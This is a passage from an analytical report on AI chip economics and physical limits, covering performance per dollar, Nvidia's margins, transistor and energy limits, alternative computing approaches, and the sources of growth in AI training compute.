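| Price | $12,000 | $30,000 | $37,000 |
| Thousand FLOP/s per transistor | 5.8 | 12.4 | 12.0 |
| Million transistors per dollar | 4.5 | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| Billion FLOP/s per dollar | 26 | 33 | 68 |

The H100 was better value than the A100 only because its design got twice as much arithmetic out of each transistor. The B200 got no more out of each transistor than the H100, but it had 2.6 times as many transistors for 1.2 times the price. From the A100 to the B200, performance per dollar grew 27% a year before adjusting for inflation, again much less than 49%.

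*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cites the rise in price per transistor from the A100 to the H100 as evidence that Moore's Law has slowed. At the prices above, a billion transistors cost $221 on the A100 and $375 on the H100. But a year or two later, Blackwell brought the price down to $178 using a refined version of the H100's process. The silicon costs only about $5 per billion transistors, so neither change can have had much to do with it.

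Logic silicon accounts for a small part of an AI chip's price. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the two logic dies at $900, the memory at $2,900 and the packaging at $1,100. Failed packages add about $1,000 per working chip, because Nvidia can't recover the dies and memory inside them. Boards, power parts and assembly make up the rest. If the cost of logic transistors doubled, the B200 would cost about 14% more to make, an increase equal to 2.4% of a $37,000 selling price.

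Memory prices now have a larger effect on the cost of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of component spending for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while logic dies stayed at 13–14%.

### Nvidia's margin and in-house chips

Nvidia's B200 sells for $37,000, almost six times its manufacturing cost. Epoch AI estimates a gross margin of about 80% on the chip, compared with about 73% for Nvidia as a whole, which also sells servers and racks containing less profitable parts. The manufacturing cost excludes research and software, so not all of the margin is profit.

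A price war could make computing cheaper without any technical progress. If Nvidia accepted a 50% margin, it would sell the B200 for $12,800, and performance per dollar would rise 2.9-fold. At a growth rate of 49% a year, the same gain takes 2.7 years. But Nvidia couldn't repeat such a cut every year, and it could later raise prices again.

Google and Amazon avoid Nvidia's margin by designing their own chips. Epoch AI prices these chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, about $4,100 for Google's TPU v6e and $4,000 for Amazon's Trainium2. At that price, the TPU v6e delivers 3.3 times as much performance per dollar as a GB200. If Google sold it at an 80% margin, it would cost about $20,000 and deliver a third less performance per dollar than the GB200.

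Both comparisons are useful, because Google gets computing at the lower price, while an outside developer who rents a TPU also pays Google's margin.

Cheap in-house chips have little effect on the overall trend and did not cause the rise in performance per dollar. Counting only Nvidia's A100, H100 and Blackwell lines lowers performance per dollar in late 2025 by about 8%, but raises its growth from the first quarter to the last from 40% to 46% a year.

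### Purchase price and cost of ownership

All these estimates leave out the cost of the servers, networks, buildings and electricity that chips need. Electricity alone is a modest expense for an Nvidia GPU. Running a B200 at its rated 1,000 watts for four years would cost about $4,000, or 11% of the purchase price, if cooling and other equipment add 44% to its power use and electricity costs eight cents per kilowatt-hour. On the same assumptions, electricity for a TPU v6e, rated at 380 watts, would cost about $1,500, or 38% of what Google pays for the chip.

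The total cost of computing can therefore fall more slowly than chip prices. If chips account for half of the total cost per operation, and a new generation halves the chip cost but cuts the other costs by only a fifth, the total falls by 35%.

Rental prices include those other costs, but also the owner's margin. AI Impacts noted that one Amazon cloud server fell from $1.17 an hour in April 2015 to $0.62 in October 2017, while GPU price-performance took at least three years to double. Renting had been about a hundred times as expensive as buying, so Amazon could cut prices substantially.

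Value for money also depends on the workload. Memory bandwidth often limits text generation, and a GB300 offers only about 1.4 times as much bandwidth per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price. Its peak arithmetic per dollar, as measured by Epoch AI, is 2.3 times as high.

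## How far are chips from their physical limits?

Heat already constrains AI chips, while the limits on transistor size and on energy per operation are probably one to two decades away. Chips could fit about four to five times as many transistors in the same area before leakage and the space needed for contacts stop transistors from shrinking. The main published estimate is that chips could become 200 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's H100, which would take about 20 years at today's pace.

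### How short can a gate be?

A gate switches a transistor off by raising an energy barrier in the channel. Some electrons have enough thermal energy to go over the barrier, and others tunnel through it, a quantum effect that grows as the barrier gets thinner. For a barrier of height φ and length L, the fractions that get across are roughly

over: exp(−φ/kT)  through: exp(−2L·√(2mφ)/ħ),

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature, m the effective mass of an electron in silicon and ħ the reduced Planck constant. Take an illustrative barrier of 0.3 electronvolts and a mass a fifth of a free electron's. At room temperature about nine electrons in a million go over the barrier, whatever its length. Tunnelling is negligible at 10 nm, equals the thermal leakage at 4.6 nm and is 60 times as large at 3 nm.

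As channels shrink, tunnelling matters sooner in a real transistor because the operating voltage tilts the barrier. According to *Fundamental constraints for the length of the MOSFET conduction channel* (2020), electrons then tunnel through a region much shorter than the channel, so an earlier estimate of 1.2 nm for the shortest possible channel is far too low. Mehrotra, Kim and colleagues found in simulations that tunnelling becomes a major problem at gate lengths below 8 nm (*Engineering Nanowire n-MOSFETs at Lg < 8 nm*, 2013). Straining the crystal or changing its orientation can make the electrons effectively heavier, which reduces tunnelling.

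Engineers have already passed some predicted limits. A 1997 analysis, *Nanoscale Field-Effect Transistors*, found silicon logic feasible down to channels of about 10 nm. Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* reports an industry forecast that channels would stop shrinking at around 12 nm. But according to Natarajan's *Intel Foundry is Paving the Way Towards the Trillion Transistor Chip*, Intel researchers presented transistors with 6 nm gates that performed well in 2024. These are research devices, and a factory would have to make billions of them nearly identical.

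### When a few atoms matter

Manufacturers used to set a transistor's threshold voltage by scattering other atoms, called dopants, through the channel. At a typical concentration of 10¹⁸ per cubic centimetre, a channel measuring 100 × 100 × 30 nm contains about 300 dopants, and the number varies randomly by about 17, or 6%. A channel measuring 6 × 20 × 3 nm would contain 0.36 on average, so about 70% of transistors would have none. *A Compact Model of Silicon-Based Nanowire Field Effect Transistor* (2014) explains that designers avoided this variation by leaving short transistors' channels undoped.

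Thickness is harder to control. A short gate can only switch off a thin channel, but Intel's researchers found that electrons scatter off the rough surfaces of silicon sheets thinner than 3 nm. Semiconductor Digest calls 3 nm a practical limit for the design. A sheet that thin is only five or six repeats of the crystal lattice thick. Below about 5 nm, thickness also affects the threshold voltage, so small irregularities in thickness make transistors behave differently from one another.

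Materials that form sheets a single molecule thick could avoid the roughness. Intel has built transistors from them, but with gates about 30 nm long.

Shorter gates alone don't add much density, because the gate pitch also has to fit an electrical contact and two insulating spacers, which are hard to shrink. The TechInsights analysis on SemiWiki concludes that single-molecule channels would allow a 5 nm gate but still need a pitch of about 30 nm, compared with about 50 nm today. It puts the practical limit at about 1,500 million transistors per square millimetre, assuming stacked transistors and cells 50 nm tall.

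That is 4.8 times TechInsights' estimate for the current 2 nm class. Intel's density formula gives only 980 million for the same dimensions, which is 3.7 times the density that TSMC's claims imply for N2. If density doubles every five to seven years, chips would reach this limit in 9 to 16 years.

### Heat and stacking

Dividing rated power by silicon area gives 48 watts per square centimetre for Nvidia's A100, 86 for the H100 and about 62 for the B200. These averages include the memory's power and don't show hotter spots on the die. An undated article by Cadence, which sells chip-design software, puts the state of the art in cooling at about 100 watts per square centimetre, using heat-spreading plates. It says imec expects up to 300 with jets of water aimed directly at the chip.

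Stacking layers of logic multiplies the heat without adding to the area of the chip's surface. If one layer gives off q watts per square centimetre and the cooling can remove H, the chip can run

n = H/q

layers at full speed. For a layer like the B200's, that is 1.6 layers with plates and 4.8 with water jets.

More layers can still help if they run slower. Switching power is proportional to V²·f, so a designer who adds a second layer can keep total power the same by lowering both voltage and frequency by 21% (2 × 0.79³ ≈ 1). Throughput then rises by 59%. If the voltage is already as low as it can go, the designer has to halve the frequency instead, and throughput doesn't rise.

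Opinions differ on how close GPUs are to that point. In the comments on *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, a 2021 essay on the room left for AI hardware, one reader argued that power already limits GPUs, so denser transistors without better efficiency would only leave more of the chip powered off. The author replied that makers run GPUs well past their most efficient speed and could use extra transistors by running the chips more slowly. The author is right that density still has some value, but the gain is limited because, at the same power, throughput can double only if the energy per operation halves.

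New chip designs also make overheating worse. Stacking transistors in pairs (CFETs) makes circuits about 1.5 times as dense, according to SemiAnalysis, but more transistors in the same area produce more heat per square centimetre. Imec found in simulations that backside power delivery could make a chip about 14°C hotter because heat spreads sideways less easily.

Memory is easier to stack than logic because only a small part of it is active at a time. Even so, memory stacked on a processor keeps the processor's heat from escaping. In a simulation by Imec, a GPU with high-bandwidth memory on top reached about 141°C, compared with 69°C for the usual side-by-side layout under the same cooling, according to WhatPSU's *Imec Unveils Breakthrough in 3D HBM-on-GPU Thermal Optimization for Next-Gen AI*.

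Stacking memory on a processor can save space and shorten connections, but it makes the processor harder to cool. In a package with memory stacked on a GPU, halving the GPU's clock frequency lowered the peak temperature from 120°C to below 100°C but made training steps 28% slower, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM on GPU architectures*. The package still did more work for its size than one with the memory beside the GPU. Imec (2025) reports that merging memory stacks, cooling both sides and slowing the GPU brought the peak down to 70.8°C.

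### Landauer's bound and real circuits

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat. Erasure turns two possible states into one, which lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2. The surroundings have to gain at least as much entropy, so they absorb heat of at least

E = kT ln 2 ≈ 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

per erased bit at room temperature. The bound applies to ordinary logic because most gates discard information. An AND gate, for example, has two input bits and one output bit, so its output doesn't always reveal its inputs.

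Reliable switching takes much more energy than Landauer's bound. The probability that heat flips a switch with an energy barrier E is roughly exp(−E/kT), which is one half at the bound. A chip with 10¹¹ transistors, a tenth of which switch in each cycle at 1 gigahertz, performs about 3 × 10²⁶ switching operations a year. To average one error a year, it needs a barrier of kT × ln(3 × 10²⁶), or 61 kT, which is 88 times the bound.

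Charging wires takes even more energy. A wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, which has hardly changed for 15 years. Charging and discharging 240 nm of wire, roughly the length per transistor today, takes C·V² = 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules at 0.7 volts, or about 8,000 times Landauer's bound.

Natarajan writes that power and energy efficiency become the "ultimate limiting factor" as transistor counts grow, and that the industry needs transistors that work well below 0.3 volts instead of at about 1 volt. Lowering the voltage that far would cut switching energy at least 11-fold, but the candidate transistors are still experimental.

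### A model of the energy limit

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient conventional chips could become. CMOS is the standard way of building logic from two complementary kinds of transistor. Their model adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

E = Q·N + c·L·N·V².

Here Q is the energy per switch, N the number of switches per operation, c the capacitance per metre of wire, L the length of wire per switch and V the voltage. Each switch charges one wire. The table gives the range that Ho and colleagues consider possible for an optimised chip doing 4-bit arithmetic.

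| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Landauer's bound plus a margin for reliability |
| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, 10% active, plus overhead |
| Capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads | Today's value, or ten times better |
| Wire per switch | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the width or spacing of future transistors |
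| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Low-voltage research and the industry roadmap |

At the geometric midpoint of every range, switching takes 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation and wires take 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which allows about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from the ranges and got a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. The mean is lower because high energy use in either switching or wires is enough to make the chip inefficient. One standard deviation is a factor of about five in either direction.

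The model excludes leakage, as well as reversible, optical and analogue computing. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion older transistors could leak 520 watts while idle, but low-leakage fin transistors would leak only about 0.01 watts.

### How many years of progress are left?

A chip's energy per operation is its power divided by its FLOP/s. For the H100 in FP16, that is 700/(989 × 10¹²), or 0.71 picojoules. Ho and colleagues assume that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, so an FP16 operation takes at least 16 times as much as a 4-bit one. The remaining room then lasts

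years = 2.7 × log₂(current energy / minimum energy)

if efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, the recent trend at a fixed number format. The table applies this to two Nvidia chips, with energy in femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule).

| Chip and format | Energy per operation | Estimated minimum | Room for improvement | Years from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022), FP16 | 708 | 3.4 | 207-fold | 21 |
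| B300 (2025), FP16 | 489 | 3.4 | 144-fold | 19 |
| B300 (2025), FP4 | 79 | 0.21 | 370-fold | 23 |

The trend would therefore reach the limit in the 2040s. If the estimate is off by a factor of five, the date moves by about six years. The B300 has more room to improve in FP4 than in FP16 because its 4-bit operations use about a sixth as much energy as its 16-bit ones, rather than a sixteenth.

These dates are probably optimistic, since the model includes only the wires inside arithmetic units. Ho and colleagues list about 5 picojoules for reading one bit from DRAM, so reading a 4-bit weight takes about 20 picojoules. If arithmetic used the estimated minimum energy, a chip would have to use each weight about 94,000 times before the arithmetic took as much energy as reading the weight. Unless memory improves too, most programs would stop becoming more efficient long before arithmetic reached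 its limit.

Some quoted limits are much stricter than this one. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) puts the floor for CMOS at around 100 femtojoules per operation and cites Ho and colleagues among its sources. The B300 already uses less energy than that per operation in FP4, and the estimate by Ho and colleagues is far lower in both formats.

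### The 2022 forecast of a GPU ceiling

Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu had earlier forecast when GPUs would stop improving. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, which they published in 2022, fits a model to 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021:

log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92·log₁₀(cores) − 0.40·log₁₀(process size in nm).

Doubling the number of cores multiplies performance by 1.9, and halving the process size multiplies it by a further 1.3. In the forecast, process size shrinks until it reaches a physical limit, most likely between 0.7 and 3 nm. Designers then add cores by using fewer transistors for each, until they can't reduce that number any further. The median dates for these two limits are 2030 and 2033. Performance levels off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP32 without tensor cores.

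In that format, the H100 reaches about 67 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.67 × 10¹⁴. Nvidia rates the RTX 5090, a 2025 gaming GPU, at about 105 trillion, and AMD rates its 2023 MI300X at 163 trillion, counting instructions that process two numbers at once. GPUs have therefore entered the range predicted for the ceiling, but the MI300X is still a factor of six below the top of that range. The B300 reaches 2,250 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, but this is not evidence against the forecast, because it comes from tensor cores and shorter numbers.

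Growth has so far matched the model's predicted rate, a doubling in the performance of top GPUs every 2.7 years. Nvidia's RTX 3090, released in 2020, reached just over 35 trillion FLOP/s. The RTX 5090, released a little more than four years later, is three times as fast, which is almost exactly the predicted rate.

The ceiling has a weaker basis because Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used the process node as a stand-in for transistor size. The two had moved together in the past, so they set the node's minimum at 0.7 nm, near the width of an atom. But imec plans a "0.3 nm" node for 2038 with a gate pitch of 39 nm, so a node name of 0.7 nm need not mark a physical limit. The model also leaves out three-dimensional designs and has no separate limit for heat.

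Electricity costs may keep computing per dollar below the level that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu forecast. At constant prices and with three years of use, they expected the final GPUs to deliver 10²² to 10²³ FP32 operations per dollar of hardware. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the energy-efficiency limit, scaled to 32 bits, that is enough for 2.6 × 10²¹ operations. Electricity would then cost at least about four times as much as the hardware.

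### Do quoted limits understate the room left?

The 2021 essay *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* argues that published limits apply to one way of building chips and are not set by physics itself. It describes a hypothetical block of 100 logic layers, each 40 micrometres thick, with 100 trillion transistors in total, almost 500 times as many as a B200. The block would still use about two billion atoms per transistor. The essay estimates that a transistor in a box 120 atoms wide on each side would need 100 times fewer atoms, including a tenfold allowance for wiring and power.

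The argument is sound for size but weaker for heat. At the B200's power per transistor, the block would give off 480 kilowatts from an area of 9 square centimetres. The essay proposes cooling channels inside the chip, but each layer would produce more than 500 watts per square centimetre, so even a channel in every layer would have to outperform the water jets that imec hopes for. Energy is therefore a tighter constraint than size, because the transistors would first need to become more efficient.

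The essay's forecast of near-term density was also too optimistic. It relied on a roadmap that implied about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028, while the B200 has 130 million. Its follow-up, *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, calls large-scale stacking "still too speculative to judge".

### Alternatives to conventional chips

Reversible computing tries to recover the energy that ordinary circuits turn into heat. Charging a capacitance C abruptly to a voltage V wastes ½CV². Charging it gradually over a time t, through a resistance R, wastes only about

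(RC/t)·CV².

Charging a circuit gradually over t = 20RC, where R is its resistance and C its capacitance, loses a tenth as much energy as charging it abruptly. A resonant circuit can then recover the charge and reuse it, but switching is slower. Logic that never discards information can also, in principle, use less energy than Landauer's bound, the minimum dissipated when a bit is erased.

Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes Ice River, a test chip from the British start-up Vaire that has the resonant power supply on the chip itself. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for a set of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at 500 megahertz on a 22 nm process. If the factor is the ratio of energy used without recovery to energy used with it, the adder saves 29%, equivalent to about 16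 months of ordinary progress.

Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune that nobody had independently verified Vaire's claim that it could halve the electricity used by many computations. The company told eeNews Europe that it had kept the logic on its first chip simple and unoptimised. The chip demonstrates that the principle works, but not that it can produce a competitive processor.

Optical computing uses light for some calculations. This avoids charging long wires but requires converting signals to and from electronic form. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* says only that optical computing is "taking its time". According to Tom's Hardware, Imec's roadmap includes optical links into and out of chips, but the logic remains electronic.

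Analogue chips calculate with continuous currents. In one design, each memory cell stores a weight as its electrical conductance G. Applying voltages V to the rows of a grid of cells produces a current in each column j of

I_j = Σ G_ij·V_i,

which is a matrix multiplication done where the weights are stored. Neuromorphic chips imitate networks of neurons, and many save energy by sending signals only when a neuron fires. Katti and colleagues compare several such chips with the H100. In the table, a TOPS is a trillion operations per second.

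| Chip | Type | TOPS per watt | TOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Loihi 2 | Digital neuromorphic | 15 | 33.9 |
| SpiNNaker2 | Digital neuromorphic | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| IBM HERMES, low precision | Analogue, in memory | 9.76 | 63.1 |
| IBM HERMES, high precision | Analogue, in memory | 2.48 | 16.1 |
| Nvidia H100 | Digital GPU | 5.65 | 3,958 |

The H100's listed rate is for 8-bit numbers and counts operations it skips because they involve zeros. Without the skipped operations, the H100 does 2.8 TOPS per watt, so Loihi 2 is about five times as efficient, and HERMES ranges from slightly less efficient to 3.5 times as efficient. These ratios are rough because the operations differ in kind and precision. It would take 63 HERMES chips in low-precision mode to match one H100's listed rate.

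Katti and colleagues do not expect racks of neuromorphic chips to work alongside GPUs in datacentres soon. Networks of spiking neurons are hard to train, the software is immature, and the conductance of analogue memory cells varies. Most of these chips run models already trained on GPUs or other conventional hardware, so they are better suited to sensors and robots than to training large models.

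## How much of the growth in AI compute comes from better chips?

Better chips account for roughly a quarter to a third of the growth in compute used to train leading AI models. Most of the rest comes from using more chips and training for longer. If chips had not improved since 2020, training compute would still have more than tripled every year.

### The size of a training run

Training compute is the total number of operations a developer uses to train one model. It is the product of four quantities:

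C = N × P × U × T.

N is the number of chips, P the peak FLOP/s of each chip, U the utilisation (the share of that peak the run achieves) and T the duration in seconds. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 35% utilisation. An H100's peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, and 90 days last 7.78 million seconds, so

C = 10⁵ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

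An error in any factor changes the result proportionally. At 27% utilisation, the average in Morand and colleagues' data, the same run comes to 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and at 40% it comes to 3.1 × 10²⁶. Training in FP8 at the same utilisation would double the number of operations, though they would be less precise.

### Growth since 2020

Epoch AI's regularly updated *Trends in AI* page estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold a year. Over five years, fourfold annual growth compounds to a 1,000-fold increase, and sixfold to a 7,800-fold increase.

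At this rate, training compute grows 25-fold in the two years it takes the number of transistors on a chip to double under Moore's Law. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, developers kept up such a pace by training for longer, using more GPUs and switching to better ones.

Training compute grows somewhat more slowly in samples that start earlier. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* shows growth of 4.4-fold a year for notable models of all kinds since 2010. In 2024, Epoch AI recommended summarizing the various samples as growth of four- to fivefold a year.

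The largest known training run is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI (now SpaceXAI), which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly twice the example above. Epoch AI still listed it as the largest in September 2026, so no closed model released in 2026 had a higher published estimate by then. Developers had much larger datacentres by that time, so they had probably done larger runs without disclosing the compute used.

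Even for 2025, many estimates are weak. Epoch AI labels its figure for Doubao-pro "high-precision" because it could calculate it from the model's size and the amount of training data. It labels its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, "speculative". It inferred that figure from comparisons with other models and considers anything from 0.5 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP probable. The fivefold trend is therefore much better evidence about the years up to 2025 than about 2026.

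### More chips and better chips

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, measured how much each source contributed to the growth in computing power. They collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers, meaning systems on a single campus that can train large models. They fitted growth rates to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started operating, between January 2019 and March 2025.

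The peak 16-bit speed of these leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year (90% confidence interval: 2.4 to 2.7). The number of chips per system and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year (1.5 to 1.8 and 1.5 to 1.7, respectively).

Subtraction can't divide this growth between the two causes, because they multiply each other. More chips alone would have made the systems 60% faster each year, and better chips alone would also have made them 60% faster. Together they give 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56, or 156%, which is 36 percentage points more than the sum. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so analysts define the share of each factor as

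share = ln(growth of the factor) / ln(total growth).

For better chips, this is ln 1.6 / ln 2.56 = 0.47/0.94, or 50%.

Comparing the record holders at the start and end of the period gives the same split between chip count and chip speed. In January 2019 the leader was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 V100s. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and H200s. Colossus has 7.2 times as many chips, and each is 7.9 times as fast, so the whole machine is 57 times as fast. That is 1.9-fold growth a year, which is less than the fitted trend because Summit was unusually large for its time.

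Pilz and colleagues think chips in the leading systems improved faster than AI chips in general because those systems use the best chips. Their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity and less than 4% of Google's TPUs, so including a few missing systems could change the estimated rates. Several of the researchers work at Epoch AI, so their results are not a fully independent check on Epoch's other estimates.

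### The same growth in dollars

Newer chips also cost more. According to Pilz and colleagues, the hardware cost of leading systems grew 1.9-fold a year after inflation, while their performance grew 2.5-fold. Performance per dollar therefore grew 2.5/1.9 = 1.32-fold a year, close to the 32% annual growth that Epoch AI had found for GPUs. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending explains 70% of the growth in these systems' performance, and cheaper computing explains 30%.

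The split is similar for training runs. Epoch AI reports that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year while training compute has grown fivefold, so spending accounts for 78% of the growth in compute (ln 3.5 / ln 5).

The dollar figures are a better guide to how much technology has helped developers, since a chip that is twice as fast at twice the price doesn't make training any cheaper. But they are less certain than the chip counts, because Pilz and colleagues had to estimate most costs from public chip prices, a fixed mark-up for servers and networks, and an assumed 15% discount. They think their cost estimate for a system could be too high or too low by a factor of about three.

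### From supercomputers to training runs

Training compute has grown fivefold a year and leading supercomputers only 2.5-fold, so another factor of two a year has to come from elsewhere. Pilz and colleagues supply most of the missing pieces:

- **Ownership.** Companies carry out nearly all of the largest training runs, and the leading company-owned systems grew 2.7-fold a year. Those of governments and universities grew only 1.9-fold.
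- **Number format.** The company systems grew 3.0-fold a year if each counts at its highest speed in 32-, 16- or 8-bit numbers. The V100 has no 8-bit mode for training and the H100 does, and one doubling spread over six years is worth about 1.12-fold a year.
- **Duration.** Epoch AI finds that training time for leading language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, based on 38 models. It expects this growth to end around 2027, because runs longer than about nine months stop being worthwhile.
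- **Utilisation and share of the cluster.** The speed that the largest runs require grew 3.4-fold a year, compared with 3.0-fold for the systems themselves. The difference is not statistically significant.

The last item combines changes in utilisation with changes in the share of a cluster that developers used. Pilz and colleagues assumed 40% utilisation throughout when they calculated the required speed, so if utilisation rose, the runs needed less hardware than they calculated. Epoch AI found that utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year in the 22 models with data, though the interval around that estimate includes no growth. Dividing 3.4 by 1.1 gives 3.1, almost the same as the growth of the systems, so the share of a cluster that developers used may not have increased.

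The table puts these factors together. Its shares are calculated from unrounded logarithms, with the first two factors taken to multiply to 2.5.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips in leading systems | 1.6 | 28% |
| Faster chips, in 16-bit numbers | 1.6 | 28% |
| Faster growth of company-owned systems | 1.08 | 5% |
| Shorter number formats | 1.11 | 7% |
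| Longer training runs | 1.4 | 21% |
| Higher utilisation or a larger share of the cluster | 1.13 | 8% |
| Unexplained | 1.05 | 3% |

Faster chips account for 28% of the growth, or 35% if shorter number formats count as an improvement in chips.

Epoch AI has also directly analysed the training runs of the ten largest models at each point since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about 40% of the growth in training compute came from more chips, 33% from longer runs and 27% from better chips.

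The estimated growth in chip speed depends on the starting year. When the sample starts in 2017, chip speed grows 1.6-fold a year instead of 1.41-fold, probably because the sample then includes more models from before tensor cores. This would raise the share of compute growth that comes from better chips to about a third.

Developers also had spare capacity. From 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned systems were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required, not counting experiments before the final run. Grok 4 seems to have used much of that spare capacity. In FP16 at 40% utilisation, its 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken all 200,000 chips in Colossus 73 days. On a tenth of the machine, the run would have taken two years, or one year in FP8.

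A lab's training runs can therefore grow faster than its total computing capacity, but only for a while. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing stock has grown about 2.2-fold a year. For the compute used in OpenAI's largest run to grow fivefold a year while training time grows 1.4-fold, the share of the stock used for that run would have to rise 5/(2.2 × 1.4) = 1.6-fold each year. That share must stop rising by the time one run uses the company's entire stock.

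### Chips sold and the largest datacentre

Epoch AI also tracks how much AI computing capacity exists, regardless of how it is used. It measures this capacity in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. These speeds exclude any gain from skipping zeros.

| Series | What it measures | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity sold | New AI chips sold worldwide in a quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
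| Total capacity | All AI chips available worldwide | Since 2022 | 3.3-fold |
| Largest datacentre | Chips at the largest single site | Since August 2024 | 3.3-fold (doubling every 7 months) |

The drop from 3.3 to 2.5 exaggerates the slowdown. The 3.3 figure is Epoch AI's estimate for total capacity, which it published before its estimate of 2.5 for quarterly sales. The earlier figure still reflected the boom of 2023, when quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold in a year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in total capacity will gradually approach the same rate, and it had already fallen to 2.6-fold by mid-2026.

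Epoch AI sees some evidence that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but it is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown might only reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's sales show the effect of a new generation of chips. The totals and ratios below are calculated from Epoch's figures for each type of chip.

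| Nvidia's sales | Third quarter 2022 | Third quarter 2023 | Third quarter 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 221,000 | 400,000 | 1,066,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 74,000 | 343,000 | 832,000 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

In the first year, the H100 replaced the A100 as Nvidia's main product, and better chips accounted for 61% of the growth in capacity. In the second year, the average chip got slightly worse because Nvidia sold many H20s, a slower model for the Chinese market, so all of the growth came from selling more chips. Over both years, better chips accounted for 35% of the growth.

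Google's TPUs are a more recent example. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 65% more chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The total computing power of the chips shipped doubled, so the average chip was about 1.2 times as fast, and better chips contributed 28% of the growth.

Only part of the AI computing capacity sold is used to train models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had 20–30% of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025, and they also use it for experiments and serving customers. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. If all of these could work as one cluster at 40% utilisation, they would finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 18 hours.

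The computing capacity of the largest datacentre is closer to what a developer could use for one training run. According to Epoch AI, this record rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus in September 2024 to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus site in May 2026. Epoch AI put SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 1.5 million by November 2026. The record has grown faster than chip sales because companies are concentrating more of their chips at single sites. But a developer may use such a site for several purposes, or spread one training run over several sites.

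Better chips also account for part of the growth in the record for computing at one site. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that this record doubles every seven months, while the record for power capacity at one site doubles every ten. Computing per watt at the largest sites has therefore grown about 1.4-fold a year, which accounts for 30% (1 − 7/10) of the growth in computing.

### Growth without better chips

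Training compute has grown fivefold a year. Dividing that by the measured 1.6-fold annual improvement in chips leaves 3.1-fold growth a year from everything else. The table multiplies 3.1 by different rates of chip improvement to show how fast training compute would have grown if chips had improved more slowly but developers had used just as many of them for just as long.

| Assumed improvement in chips | Factor per year | Growth of training compute per year | Growth over five years |
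|---|---|---|---|
| As measured in leading systems | 1.6 | 5.0-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Density of Nvidia's GPUs, doubling every four years | 1.19 | 3.7-fold | 710-fold |
| Logic density since 2020, doubling about every six years | 1.12 | 3.5-fold | 530-fold |
| None | 1 | 3.1-fold | 300-fold |

If chips had improved only as fast as transistor density, training compute would have grown about 3.5- to 3.7-fold a year instead of fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, density accounts for 7–11% of the actual growth. The rest of the improvement in chips came from tensor cores, larger packages and other design changes.

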